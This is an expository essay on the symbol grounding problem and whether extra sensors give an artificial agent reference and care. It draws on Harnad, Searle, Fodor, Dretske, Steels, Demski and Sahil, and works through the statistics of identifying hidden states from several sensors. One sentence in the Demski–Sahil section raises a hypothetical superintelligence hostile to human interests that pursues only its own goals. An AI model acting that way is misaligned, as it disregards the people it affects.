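# Whether more sensors can ground an artificial agent's concepts in the world

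## What is the dispute about sensors and grounding?

The symbol grounding problem is how a machine's internal states can be about things in the world when the machine processes those states only according to their form. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued over it since the 1980s, at first about rule-following programs and lately about language models and robots. One answer is that such machines lack contact with the world and that sensors such as cameras, microphones, pressure pads and thermometers can supply it. Some researchers reply that sensors deliver only information, and that an agent with nothing at stake in the world will not care about what it senses or keep its concepts attached to the right things.

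A kitchen robot's program might contain the token CUP, along with rules that link it to other tokens: a CUP is a CONTAINER, a CONTAINER can hold LIQUID, and LIQUID spills when its CONTAINER tips. An engineer can understand these rules immediately, but the program would run exactly as before if the engineer replaced every token with an arbitrary string, such as G0417 for CUP and G0932 for LIQUID. The original token meant "cup" only because of how the engineer understood it. Philosophers use "referent" for the thing a word or concept is about, and "grounding" is whatever connects the two without an engineer's help.

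The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compared the program's situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads to more entries, and the reader goes round and round without ever arriving at a thing. An adult who already speaks another language might just manage it, as cryptologists do with dead scripts, by drawing on that language and on ordinary experience. Somebody trying to learn a first language this way could not, and a purely symbolic program has no first language. (Harnad was building on John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by rule without understanding them.)

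Many defenders of symbolic AI expected that a program would need only some "peripheral devices" to see what its symbols referred to. Harnad thought this trivialised the problem, since picking the right objects out of raw sensory input is most of what cognition consists of. His own solution also relied on the senses. He proposed detectors that learn to find objects, such as cups, in sensory input, with names attached to the detectors.

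### Four things that "grounding" can mean

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains grounding with the example of a chair. According to the primer, what the word means to people includes what chairs look like, the muscle memory of fitting into one, and the relief of sitting down after a long time standing. Relief fits oddly in what otherwise reads like a list of sensory channels. A pressure sensor can register that weight has come off a pair of legs, but there is relief only if the tiredness of those legs matters to someone.

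So the word "grounding" covers several things, and the cup is enough to tell four of them apart.

The least demanding sense of grounding is connection. If a robot has a camera and a detector trained so that the token CUP becomes active when a cup stands on the counter, the state of the token depends on the state of the kitchen. Any working sensor in a suitable place can provide this connection. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) grants that a robot's sensors can causally connect outside reality with internal symbols, but treats "aboutness" as a wider problem.

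Connecting a token to a sensor does not settle what the token refers to. Suppose an agent's token CUP becomes active when its camera faces a cup on the counter. The token then correlates with the cup, but also with a pattern of light on the lens, a curved white surface and an object the agent's owner drinks from. The token also becomes active when someone holds up a photograph of a cup, which is an error if the token refers to cups but not if it refers to a certain look. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five uses of "grounding" in the literature, two of which matter here. Sensorimotor grounding links a concept to sensory representations inside the same system, while referential grounding links a representation to the thing itself. A camera image is another internal state, so tying CUP to the image leaves open what the image is about. Harnad had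 conceded that the raw sensory copies in his scheme no more "mean" their objects than the image in a camera does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that smoke carries information about fire but does not by itself represent anything. A state becomes a candidate for representing fire when some system uses the information and there is a standard by which the state can be wrong. They look for that standard in a history of selection or learning. They argue that extra senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so a model trained only on text might have it, while one also trained on images might not. Even on a view more favorable to sensors, a camera supplies material for reference, and something else must determine what that material is about.

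Another question is whether the token CUP, if it refers to cups today, will keep referring to them when the agent's sensors or surroundings change. The owner might replace the camera with an infrared one, through which a mug of hot tea and an empty mug look very different, or move to a house where everyone drinks from bowls. Sahil, an AI safety researcher who publishes under that one name, gives the example of a language model whose training stopped in 2022 and which might take "yesterday" to be 31 December 2021. A clock would fix that error, and sensors in general look useful here because an agent with several channels has more chances to notice that an old cue no longer indicates what it used to. But when the camera and pressure pad give conflicting results about whether an object is a cup, the agent still needs something to determine which of them is tracking what it meant.

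Finally, there is care, a disposition to be moved to act for the sake of something rather than merely register it. A robot's camera can record a cup sliding towards the edge of a counter, but the recording alone doesn't make the robot reach out. A programmer can add a rule or an objective that does, and much of the disagreement is about whether the result is care or an imitation of it.

Sahil uses "sensitivity" to mean both registering something and being moved by it. An agent is sensitive to something when its meaningfulness spurs "responsive caring action". An engineer calls a thermometer sensitive if its readings vary finely with temperature, but by Sahil's definition it has no sensitivity, and neither does a person who hears every word of a complaint and remains unmoved. One reader objected that a superintelligence hostile to human interests would be extremely sensitive to context in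 the service of its own goals. Sahil answered that someone moved only by their own goals is insensitive to yours, and that giving existing machinery more local information does not produce the caring response. This definition is consistent, but it does not yet show that a system without care would get anything wrong about the world, which is what people who trust sensors will want to know.

### Demski, Sahil and the footnotes

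Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, presents both answers in his essay *Questioning Computationalism*. Its comment thread suggests that he published it in early 2026. Computationalism is the view that a mind is a computation, so any hardware running the right computation would have the same mind. The essay centers on a dialogue, so readers need to keep track of who is speaking.

Demski wrote most of the dialogue, mostly in December 2023, and Sahil wrote some of it. One speaker represents something like computationalism, and the opponent represents something like "fine-grained functionalism". On this view, minds are still a matter of how things function, but the low-level workings of living tissue are more important than computationalists suppose. Demski warns that the computationalist does not perfectly express his own view, nor the opponent Sahil's. Sahil commented on a draft, and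 Demski included the comments as footnotes, often with replies. A fair number of these comments are complaints about the opponent, who is supposed to be on Sahil's side.

Early on, the opponent asks the computationalist to imagine learning about the world with a completely numb body. The computationalist admits that his robot cannot feel its gears grinding, "but we can always add more sensors." The opponent replies that numbness was only an analogy for a lack of the striving that makes up a body, in which every cell works to keep itself in order. The computationalist proposes simulating the cells. The opponent objects that the simulation would be numb to the hardware it runs on, and the computationalist again offers sensors. He sees no need to cover the robot in cell-sized ones, because he would start by discarding most of them as redundant. He says that a battery gauge can stand in for hunger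 and that he can simulate what adrenaline does. When the opponent says that ChatGPT has no reason to care about the real world because it has nothing at stake, the computationalist partly agrees, but expects sensors and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to solve this.

The computationalist treats whatever the opponent says is missing as a missing input, and the opponent has trouble saying what else it could be. One commenter complained that "Doesn't that seem somehow important?" is a poor argument when a brain and a language model differ in so many ways. The opponent asks roughly that question about the cells, so the criticism seems fair to the character, but Sahil's own notes are harder to dismiss.

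When the computationalist again proposes adding sensors, Sahil writes, "Sure, you could. But does it care?" He argues that people can now detect things at subatomic scales but haven't begun to want to preserve themselves at that scale. The instruments changed what physicists know but not what they care about, and he sees no reason to expect a machine to respond differently to new sensors. In another note, he states the general rule that machine sensors "can transfer causal info, not telic care", where "telic" means directed at an end. He thinks a living sensor would help if it had some self-care of its own and a close connection to the rest of the body. A video camera has neither, and a machine that has one "might not care very much to keep the camera intact."

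Demski does not accept the rule. He says that in reinforcement learning the reward signal is also an input, and it shapes what the agent pursues. He also does not see how the subatomic example is meant to work, because the fact that humans sense something without coming to care about it does not show that other agents will not come to care about other things. Sahil agrees that his argument makes this inference, and supports it by saying that present science and technology are bad at creating qualia, the felt qualities of experience. For readers who dislike talk of qualia, he gives the example of friendship between two animals, which he says no technology can manufacture either. In his account, breeders who domesticate animals create conditions in which friendliness can arise, rather than installing it.

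If people can sense a thing for decades without coming to care about it, as in the subatomic example, then sensing does not automatically produce care. This refutes the view that a new sensory channel is enough to motivate an agent, but not Demski's suggestion that a designer might attach care to a channel by other means.

Demski also distinguishes map-like care from blueprint-like care, which Sahil's "sensitivity" blurs. Map-like care for the cup means keeping accurate track of where it stands and how full it is, as a mapmaker corrects a map to fit the land. Blueprint-like care means acting to keep the cup in one piece, as a builder changes a site to fit a drawing. Demski thinks map-like care arises easily, because he expects that as systems grow more intelligent, it becomes very hard to keep them from forming beliefs about the wider world. The computationalist's example is a Go-playing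 program that has studied so many human games that it starts to guess about humans. Demski's doubts about how easily care can arise concern only the blueprint-like sort.

Sahil replies by asking why Demski, who is intelligent enough to know him, does not mind that Sahil's atoms have changed since they last met. Demski says that this confuses knowing with caring, and he is right on the narrow point that not minding about atoms is no evidence against having true beliefs about them. But Sahil says elsewhere in the notes that by a mind's "connection" to something he means knowing and caring together. He doubts that the two can be separated as neatly as maps and blueprints can, so the distinction is part of what they disagree about.

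In other respects the two men are closer than their slogans suggest. Sahil allows that a machine could care about something outside itself. He calls this "Not impossible, just requiring integration" and compares it to making someone fall in love with you. Integration is his word for a close fit between what an agent cares about and the physical body or hardware it depends on. Demski's earlier explainer of Sahil's ideas, *What, if not agency?* (September 2025), likens integration to equilibrium in a game, which the players cannot work out from first principles and have to reach by interacting. It also sets out Sahil's argument about reference. Part of believing or wanting something is being able to refer to it, so a change of hardware that disturbs an agent's references also disturbs its beliefs and desires. Sahil's example is a person copied into a computer without knowing it. Demski thought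 a little work would fix the references, and called this argument perhaps the part he was most sceptical about. He was still unconvinced by the time of *Questioning Computationalism*.

Sahil does not much like the word "grounding". When the opponent says that the body's many low-level exchanges with its surroundings are there "for grounding my references", Sahil accepts this with a reservation, and he later says that the problem does not need grounding at all. He objects to the suggestion of a foundation, as if humans had some privileged contact with the real world that machines lack. He thinks that everything, including simulations, is in reality, and that minds differ in what they can know and care about. Demski replies that he takes "symbol grounding" to be just a term for the problem of reference.

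### What there is to test

The two also argued briefly over evidence. Sahil told Demski that he would not get evidence here. Demski objected that Sahil was asking him for a leap of faith and accused him of something close to self-deception. He then retracted the accusation in an editor's note, because Sahil's position "makes plenty of empirical predictions." Separating three claims in the dialogue makes it easier to see what those predictions might be.

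One claim is that, with enough sensor channels of the right kind, the robot's concept CUP will come to refer to cups and will keep referring to them when the camera, kitchen or crockery changes. The computationalist in the dialogue assumes something like this throughout. Sahil predicts problems with keeping the reference stable. He says the way AI systems refer may closely resemble the human way for a while and then turn "totally bizarre beyond specific contexts."

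A separate claim is that sensors are enough to make an agent care about things. Few people defend this claim if it means that a camera or a thermometer brings motivation with it, and Demski does not. His version also needs a reward signal, and whether that signal makes an agent care about the cup or only about the reward is a question about training as much as about sensing.

The remaining claim, that reference depends on care, connects the other two. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, defends a modest form of it. He argues that a system without goals cannot succeed or fail, so it cannot use a symbol rightly or wrongly, and its symbols therefore have no meaning. He also holds that goals are not enough for meaning, since plants and protozoa have goals but no semantics. Sahil's form is more demanding because he wants the agent's cares to fit the body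 it depends on. A robot that merely has the goal of clearing the table would meet Müller's requirement for goals without meeting Sahil's condition.

Someone who denies that reference depends on care can agree with Sahil that no camera will ever make the robot care about a broken cup, and still think that the robot's token refers to cups. On that view, whether the robot cares is a question about what it will do, and sensors could still be a source of reference. But if reference does depend on care, and sensors do not provide care, then sensors alone cannot secure reference, however many there are.

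## Why might sensors be enough?

The case for sensors developed as a reply to John Searle, who argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. He was criticizing software that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, even though the story leaves that out, and some of its admirers concluded that it understood the story.

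Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined carrying out a computer program by hand. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for which shapes to hand back in response to other shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he returns answers. With good enough rules, his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he has no idea which shapes mean "hamburger". Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

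### The robot reply

Researchers at Yale suggested giving the program a body. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, held and eaten one. A computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs could connect its symbols to hamburgers in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Daniel Dennett, Margaret Boden, Jerry Fodor and Stevan Harnad among those who have endorsed some version of this reply.

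Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols by their form, because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. This was awkward for opponents who had claimed that the right program was enough. It isn't a problem for a defender of sensors, because sensors are meant to provide those relations.

Searle's main answer was to imagine himself back in the room, now inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. In *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, Nasuto and Bishop use this argument against roboticists who think their machines merely have too few sensors. Adding touch, or a sense of where the robot's limbs are, gives the man inside "larger rule-books" and more numbers to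 correlate. They think anyone who attributes mental states to such a robot should also attribute them to a modern car.

This answer may fail. The man in the robot's head cannot tell where his symbols come from. To conclude from this that the robot's symbols are not about anything, we must assume that a symbol can connect with a hamburger only if whatever handles the symbol knows about the connection. Nothing in a human head meets that condition. A cell in the visual cortex, for example, receives impulses from other cells and cannot tell whether they began in an eye or at an electrode. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made the related point that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

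Some people objected that the whole system might understand even if the man inside it did not. Searle's general answer was that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, so that the system contained nothing outside him. That may work for a rule book, but he can't memorise a camera. To become the whole robot, he would have to turn light into signals himself, and if he did that with his own eyes, he would see actual objects, such as hamburgers. Nasuto and Bishop, who side with Searle, accept that he would start learning Chinese at once if he could deal with the world directly, but they attribute this to the meanings he would bring with him.

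Describing the camera's output as more symbols is accurate about the signals' shape but leaves out their causes. Suppose someone replaced the kitchen robot's live camera feed with a recording from another kitchen. The man would follow his rule book exactly as before, while the robot reached for cups that weren't there. The robot's success therefore depends on where the signals come from, even though no part of the robot checks their origin. Because the description omits that origin, it cannot show that the origin has no bearing on what the signals are about.

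In his 1980 response to Searle, Fodor argued that a little man shuffling symbols may be the wrong sort of causal link between a computer and the world, but that it doesn't follow that every link is wrong. He later argued instead that a man who deliberately carries out a program's steps isn't running the program at all, which Searle thought was perhaps the most desperate criticism anyone had made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show that the man's ignorance is evidence only about the man. If asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might name a friend standing in front of it, while Searle, in the room and asked the same question in English over the telephone, would complain about seeing the same four walls.

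This removes an objection, but it doesn't show that the robot's symbols refer to anything. Searle was also arguing about understanding, which he later tied closely to consciousness. A machine's symbols might refer to hamburgers even if the machine understood nothing.

Nasuto and Bishop raise a further objection with the question "Are you hungry?" A rule book can capture relations between outside things, because those are patterns in data, but it has no entry for the hunger of the man using it. If the people outside locked him in, he would eventually starve, even while answering questions about food in fluent Chinese. A defender of sensors could install a battery gauge and make the robot's answer depend on its charge. Nasuto and Bishop would reply that a formal system has no physiological states to report. Their objection seems strongest as a claim that the robot doesn't care about its charge,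 since the gauge does at least make the answer depend on the right part of the robot.

### Harnad's design

Fodor admitted that nobody knew which causal links were the right ones. In 1990, Harnad proposed a design that builds them up from the sensory surface.

The lowest level consists of what he calls iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. They preserve the pattern instead of coding it in arbitrary tokens. A system can lay one copy over another and measure the mismatch to tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are, without knowing what either is.

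To name things, a system needs more than sensory copies, because a horse produces endlessly many of them and they blend into those produced by mules and donkeys. The system also needs a detector that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the detector's output a categorical representation. Some detectors may be innate, but he expected that a system would have to learn most of them. A neural network would receive sensory copies along with feedback about their names, and adjust its connections until it sorted them correctly. The result is provisional, because the detector might misclassify a new animal and the network would then need to learn more.

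The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, which the system can combine to define new ones. Harnad's example is "zebra", defined as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight could use this definition to identify a zebra the first time they saw one, because the new word inherits its grounding from the old ones. Sensors therefore have to ground only a basic vocabulary, which can be used to define other words.

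The kitchen robot's sensors limit what its symbols can be taken to mean, and the man in the room had no such limit on his. In a program without sensors, CUP could stand for a chess piece just as well as for a cup. Once a detector controls CUP, a robot that finds, sorts and fetches cups behaves in ways that don't fit the chess interpretation. Harnad thought that enough behaviour of this kind could fix a system's meanings. His standard was a "Total Turing Test", in which a machine has to match people in dealing with objects as well as in conversation.

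Harnad did not think a designer could meet this standard by plugging cameras into a computer. A transducer turns one form of energy into another, as a retina or a camera chip turns light into electrical signals. *Harnad responds*, a reply to the computer scientist Patrick Hayes, distinguishes a computer connected to transducers from a system that partly consists of them. Harnad hypothesizes that people are largely sensorimotor transducers, and that the activity of those transducers is part of thinking rather than input to it. No program can turn a general-purpose computer into a transducer, so someone has to add one. This counts against the idea that thinking is only computation, and it explains why Searle could not play every part of a robot by following rules.

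Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, called Harnad's appeal to transduction ad hoc. He thought that Harnad had picked it because it escapes the Chinese room, and that no study of how brains produce thought supported the choice. The objection has some merit. A robot with a camera already includes a transducer if we count the whole robot as the system, so the distinction does not tell an engineer what to build differently. In a reply printed with Searle's article, Harnad wrote that causal interaction with objects "is not just syntax any more". But he also asked whether grounding gives a system meanings of its own, or only a stronger version of the borrowed meaning that words have in a book.

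Harnad's answer was that meaning has to be felt. He wrote that there is something it is like to think that the cat is on the mat, and that without this feeling a system's states can at best be interpreted as if they meant something. He has kept to this view, arguing in 2012 that a robot with fully grounded symbols might still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. Even passing his Total Turing Test would not guarantee that a robot feels anything. So although Harnad did the most to put the senses at the centre of the problem, he thinks sensorimotor grounding is necessary for meaning but not sufficient. His reason differs from Sahil's, because he requires feeling and does not say that a system needs a stake in its own survival for its words to refer to cats.

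### Information, and how a symbol can be wrong

One could still object that Harnad's design never gets outside the machine, since a sensory copy is another internal state. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports the philosopher William Rapaport's argument that the design at best "widens the circle" of words. Answering this objection requires a relation that connects the internal state to the thing itself, and the best-known candidate is information.

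Fred Dretske developed the idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that there is a cup on the counter if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability of a cup is 1, and if it would be less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone. In symbols, where k is the background knowledge:

P(cup | signal, k) = 1, while P(cup | k) < 1.

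The relation depends on laws and circumstances in the world, so it can hold without an interpreter. It is also defined without reference to goals or care. Similarly, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on Dretske and Fodor when it says that humans have a direct causal and perceptual coupling to the world that language models lack.

The difficulty is explaining how the robot can make an error. Photographs of cups also activate its token CUP, so the probability of a cup, given an active token, is below 1. The token therefore doesn't carry the information that a cup is present, only that there is either a cup or a photograph of one. If that is what the token means, the robot makes no mistake when someone holds up a photograph. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error adds another "or" to the symbol's meaning.

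Dretske's solution was to separate a learning period, when the token gets its content, from later use. During learning, a trainer corrects the robot until CUP responds only to cups. If a photograph activates CUP after that, the robot has made an error. Fodor objected that a photograph would also have activated CUP if the trainer had shown the robot one during learning, so the token had been tracking cups-or-photographs all along. The line between learning and use also looks arbitrary for a system that never stops learning.

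Fodor's own proposal, set out in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and later expanded, is known as asymmetric dependence. Cups and photographs of cups both activate a robot's CUP token, but the photographs do so only because cups do. If cups had never activated the token, photographs would not either. Real cups, however, would still activate it if an engineer added a depth sensor that stopped flat pictures from doing so. Because the dependence runs only one way, the token refers to cups, and its response to a photograph is a mistake.

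Fodor's account of reference gives solid support to the case for sensors. Extra sensors let a machine break the false connections between a token and its causes while keeping the true one, as the account requires. The account also conflicts with the claim that reference requires goals, since it explains error without appealing to what the robot wants. But it doesn't explain what in the robot produces this pattern of connections. A detector trained on camera images may respond to a certain look. Its responses to cups and to photographs would then both depend on that look, leaving open which cause the token refers to. Dretske later appealed to what a state has the function of indicating, which brought him close to teleosemantics.

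### Robots that name things

Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, tried to settle the question by experiment. In his Talking Heads experiment, which began in 1999, software agents looked through movable cameras at coloured shapes on a whiteboard and played a guessing game. One agent picked a shape and searched for a feature that set it apart from the others in view, such as being red or on the left. It then produced a word for that feature, inventing one if it had none, and its partner guessed which shape it meant. After a wrong guess, the speaker indicated the right shape, and both agents adjusted their categories and the strength of their links between words and categories. Over many games, the agents, which began with no words, settled on a shared vocabulary.

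Steels later used humanoid robots that developed names for colours, and in 2008 he published a chapter called *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?* He meant that researchers now knew how to build groups of agents that create their own symbols, grounded in their interactions with the world and with one another. No programmer had given the robots their words, and a robot that heard one could use it to find the right object.

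Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had set a stricter standard three years earlier, in a review of fifteen years of work on the problem. Their "zero semantical commitment condition" forbids a designer to build meanings into an agent or supply them from outside. The agent may have perceptual and computational abilities, but it must produce the meanings itself. They found that none of the proposals they examined met this condition. Harnad's network, for example, learns from feedback about the correct names, which has to come from someone who already knows what a horse is.

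Steels's agents came closer to meeting Taddeo and Floridi's condition, since they invented their own names. But engineers designed the game, deciding that an agent should try to single out one object, that a pointing gesture should indicate the intended object, and that agreement should count as success. Whether this breaks the condition depends on whether a success signal is a meaning or only an ability. The condition may also be too strict, because babies are born with a great deal that evolution has supplied, and nobody concludes that their words are meaningless. For the question about sensors, it matters more that the agents relied on a task they could fail at as well as on cameras. This is close to what Müller asks for when he argues that symbols need goals. The goal did not have to be the agents' own survival, or anything else that Sahil would recognise as care.

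### Do words need sensors at all?

Some philosophers think that reference doesn't require even this much equipment. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't refer to anyone. They then imagine that a friend, Luke, sends the same words in a text message after reading a single mistaken sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke's message is about Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Yet Luke has never met Peano, could not tell him from Gödel, and has no substantive true beliefs about him.

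Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. On this view, Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it leads back, through earlier speakers and writers, to Peano himself. Similarly, if someone who can't tell an elm from a beech points at an elm and calls it a beech, the remark is false, so "beech" must still refer to beeches when that person uses it.

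A language model trained only on text is in a similar position to Luke. The strings of letters it receives have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of sensory contact is the wrong reason to doubt that a model's words refer, and that the real issue is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They do not claim to have proved that the words refer.

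Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to a simpler system. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. It has no senses, and its input is a list of about 100,000 numbers drawn from her finances and social media. Its wiring doesn't make the output an assessment of credit, since the same network could have learned to identify people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever instead explain what the output means by the network's causal history, in which programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of earlier cases. They think existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human speakers and need adapting for machines, while Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may work unchanged.

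In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a history is not enough. They cite Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, who held that a person borrows a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as others have used it. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, because their training gives them at most an aim of predicting tokens. This argument is harder to dismiss than their second one, that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it concerns an animal or a piece of sports equipment. That may be true of the token's initial code, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that models then build representations that depend on context, so the ambiguity need not last.

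Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require some intention, perhaps an implicit one like those we ascribe to small children, and they leave open whether models can have it. To illustrate this possibility, they describe Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with the world. He learns to use the screen well, and they expect most people to accept that he can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a living human being, and one of his messages is "Get me out of here!" Someone who believes that reference depends on having something at stake could accept that Izzy can refer to Peano but deny that a language model can.

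If the inheritance view is right, a text-trained model's word "cup" can refer to cups without a camera, because the people who wrote its training text had handled cups. The view still requires someone in the chain of speakers to have had senses. Harnad's "zebra" works in a similar way inside a single mind, where one word gets its connection to the world from other words that are grounded in perception. On the inheritance view, a model's false beliefs about cups also need not change what its word refers to. The view is less helpful for explaining how the robot's internal token CUP refers, because no community of speakers uses that token. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a more general worry that reference looks too thin if it is only a historical link from a word back to an object.

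Inheritance also fails for words whose reference changes from one use to the next, such as "yesterday" in Sahil's example. A robot can't learn from the history of "cup" which cup its owner means by "that one", so it needs a camera or someone to tell it.

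## What does another sensor settle, and what does it leave open?

Suppose the kitchen robot needs to know whether the room is warm or cold, and the two are equally likely. It has a thermometer that is right 90% of the time, an infrared camera that is right 80% of the time and a floor pad that is right 70% of the time. Each reads either "warm" or "cold". Their errors are independent, so when the thermometer is wrong, the camera is no more likely than usual to be wrong. The robot can work out all three accuracies by counting how often the sensors agree, even though nobody has told it how reliable they are and it has no other access to the room.

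### Three sensors and a room

The calculation is easier with warm coded as +1 and cold as −1. A sensor's strength is then the average product of its reading and the true state, which equals its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong. The thermometer has a strength of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the camera 0.6 and the floor pad 0.4. A sensor that guessed at random would have a strength of 0.

The robot can't measure these strengths directly, because it would have to know the true state. But it can measure the correlation between any two sensors, which with this coding is the average product of their readings. Because the errors are independent, each correlation equals the product of the two strengths:

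- thermometer and camera: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- thermometer and floor pad: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- camera and floor pad: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

To find the thermometer's strength, the robot multiplies the two correlations that involve the thermometer and divides by the one that doesn't. The other two strengths cancel, which leaves the square of the thermometer's:

√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

The same method gives 0.6 for the camera and 0.4 for the floor pad.

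With only the thermometer and the camera, the robot would know only the product of their strengths, 0.48. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 have that product, but so do 0.96 and 0.5, which would make the thermometer right 98% of the time and the camera 75%. Counting agreements for another year would not help, because every pair of strengths with the same product gives the same expected rate of agreement. Adding the floor pad lets the robot work out how good the other two sensors are, even though the pad is the worst of the three.

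Statisticians call a model identifiable if perfect knowledge of the observations would fix its hidden quantities. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, built on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal that covers three sensors and any number of hidden states. For each sensor, list the probabilities of its readings in every state. The sensor's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that any k of those lists are linearly independent, which roughly measures how well the sensor separates the states. If r is the number of states and I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the three ranks, the observations fix the model whenever

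I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

In the room example, r is 2, so the ranks must add up to at least 6. If all three sensors do better or worse than chance, each has a rank of 2 and the total is exactly 6. If the floor pad performed at chance, its rank would be 1, the total would drop to 5, and the formula for the thermometer's strength would divide by zero.

More states require more sensors, though the number grows slowly. Allman and colleagues proved that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 sensors with two readings each are enough for r states, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three sensors for two states, five for four states and 21 for a thousand. The result has exceptions, such as when sensors are useless, but these make up a negligible share of the possibilities. Having more observable facts than unknowns is not always enough to settle the model. With three states and four two-valued sensors, there are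 15 independent facts to observe and 14 unknowns, but infinitely many models fit because the facts overlap in what they reveal about the unknowns.

A single sensor can sometimes do the same by taking readings over time. If the room's next state depends only on its present state, three successive readings from one two-valued sensor are normally enough to identify a two-state model. The process must have some memory, because nothing would link the readings if the room were warm or cold at random from one moment to the next.

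All these results assume that the sensors' errors are independent given the hidden state. Suppose sunlight through the window sometimes causes errors in the thermometer and the camera together, raising their correlation from 0.48 to 0.60. The formula then gives the thermometer's strength as 0.89 instead of the true 0.80. The theorems also assume unlimited data and a known number of hidden states. The last assumption is a strong one for a theory of concepts, because a robot exploring a kitchen would have to find out how many kinds of thing there are.

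Many sensors return numbers that mix several causes. The brightness of a pixel, for example, depends on the lamp, the paint and the angle. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) considered the case where the causes vary independently and a sensor mixes them through an unknown nonlinear function. Earlier mathematicians had shown that nobody can recover the causes from one view without further assumptions. Gresele and colleagues proved that two views can be enough. Their method trains a classifier to tell whether two recordings come from the same moment. Matched and unmatched pairs differ only in whether the recordings share the same causes, so a perfect classifier of the right form has to recover them.

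The title of "The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem," by Gresele and colleagues, refers to the stone that helped Champollion read hieroglyphs because it carried the same decree in Greek, which he knew. Gresele and colleagues imagine a stone with only two texts, both in unknown languages. A scholar with that stone is better off than Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, because each version of the decree limits how the other can be read. But the scholar ends up with a common code for both texts and would still need to connect that code to what the decree was about.

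The proof requires each view to preserve all the (noisy) sources, and the noise to affect each source separately. The views must also be "sufficiently distinct", a technical condition, because a second camera that duplicated the first would add nothing. Even then, the method recovers each source only on an unknown and possibly uneven scale, like a thermometer with irregularly spaced markings. If both views are noisy, the noise stays mixed in with the recovered sources. With infinitely many views and noise that adds to the signal, only the unit and zero point of each scale remain unknown, as with a temperature reading that could be in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

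### Which state, and which cause?

The robot in the warm room has a further ambiguity that no number of sensors can remove. If we reverse every strength to −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 and swap the two states, all the correlations stay the same, because two minus signs cancel. Allman and colleagues call this label swapping, and a model with r states allows r! ways to assign the labels. *Estimating multivariate latent-structure models* (2016) describes the equivalent freedom in its own setting as "an inherently unresolvable ambiguity". The robot could assume that its sensors are usually right, but then someone must already have decided which reading counts as "warm".

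This ambiguity barely weakens the case for sensors. A robot that calls one state G0417 and opens a window whenever G0417 holds still tracks warmth. The label matters when the robot has to understand its owner's word "warm", and a few remarks by the owner on hot afternoons would be enough to connect the word to G0417.

Naming the hidden state is riskier when the name implies a claim about what the state is. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a warning by the statistician Brian Everitt about factor analysis, which explains correlations between test scores by hidden factors. Investigators name a factor, such as "verbal ability", and then treat it as a thing in its own right. Everitt held that a hidden variable can never be more than what the observed variables contain. That is too strong for the robot, because its sensors respond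 to a real room. But he was right that the name doesn't come from the calculation. The calculation yields a common cause with strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the engineer adds that this cause is the temperature.

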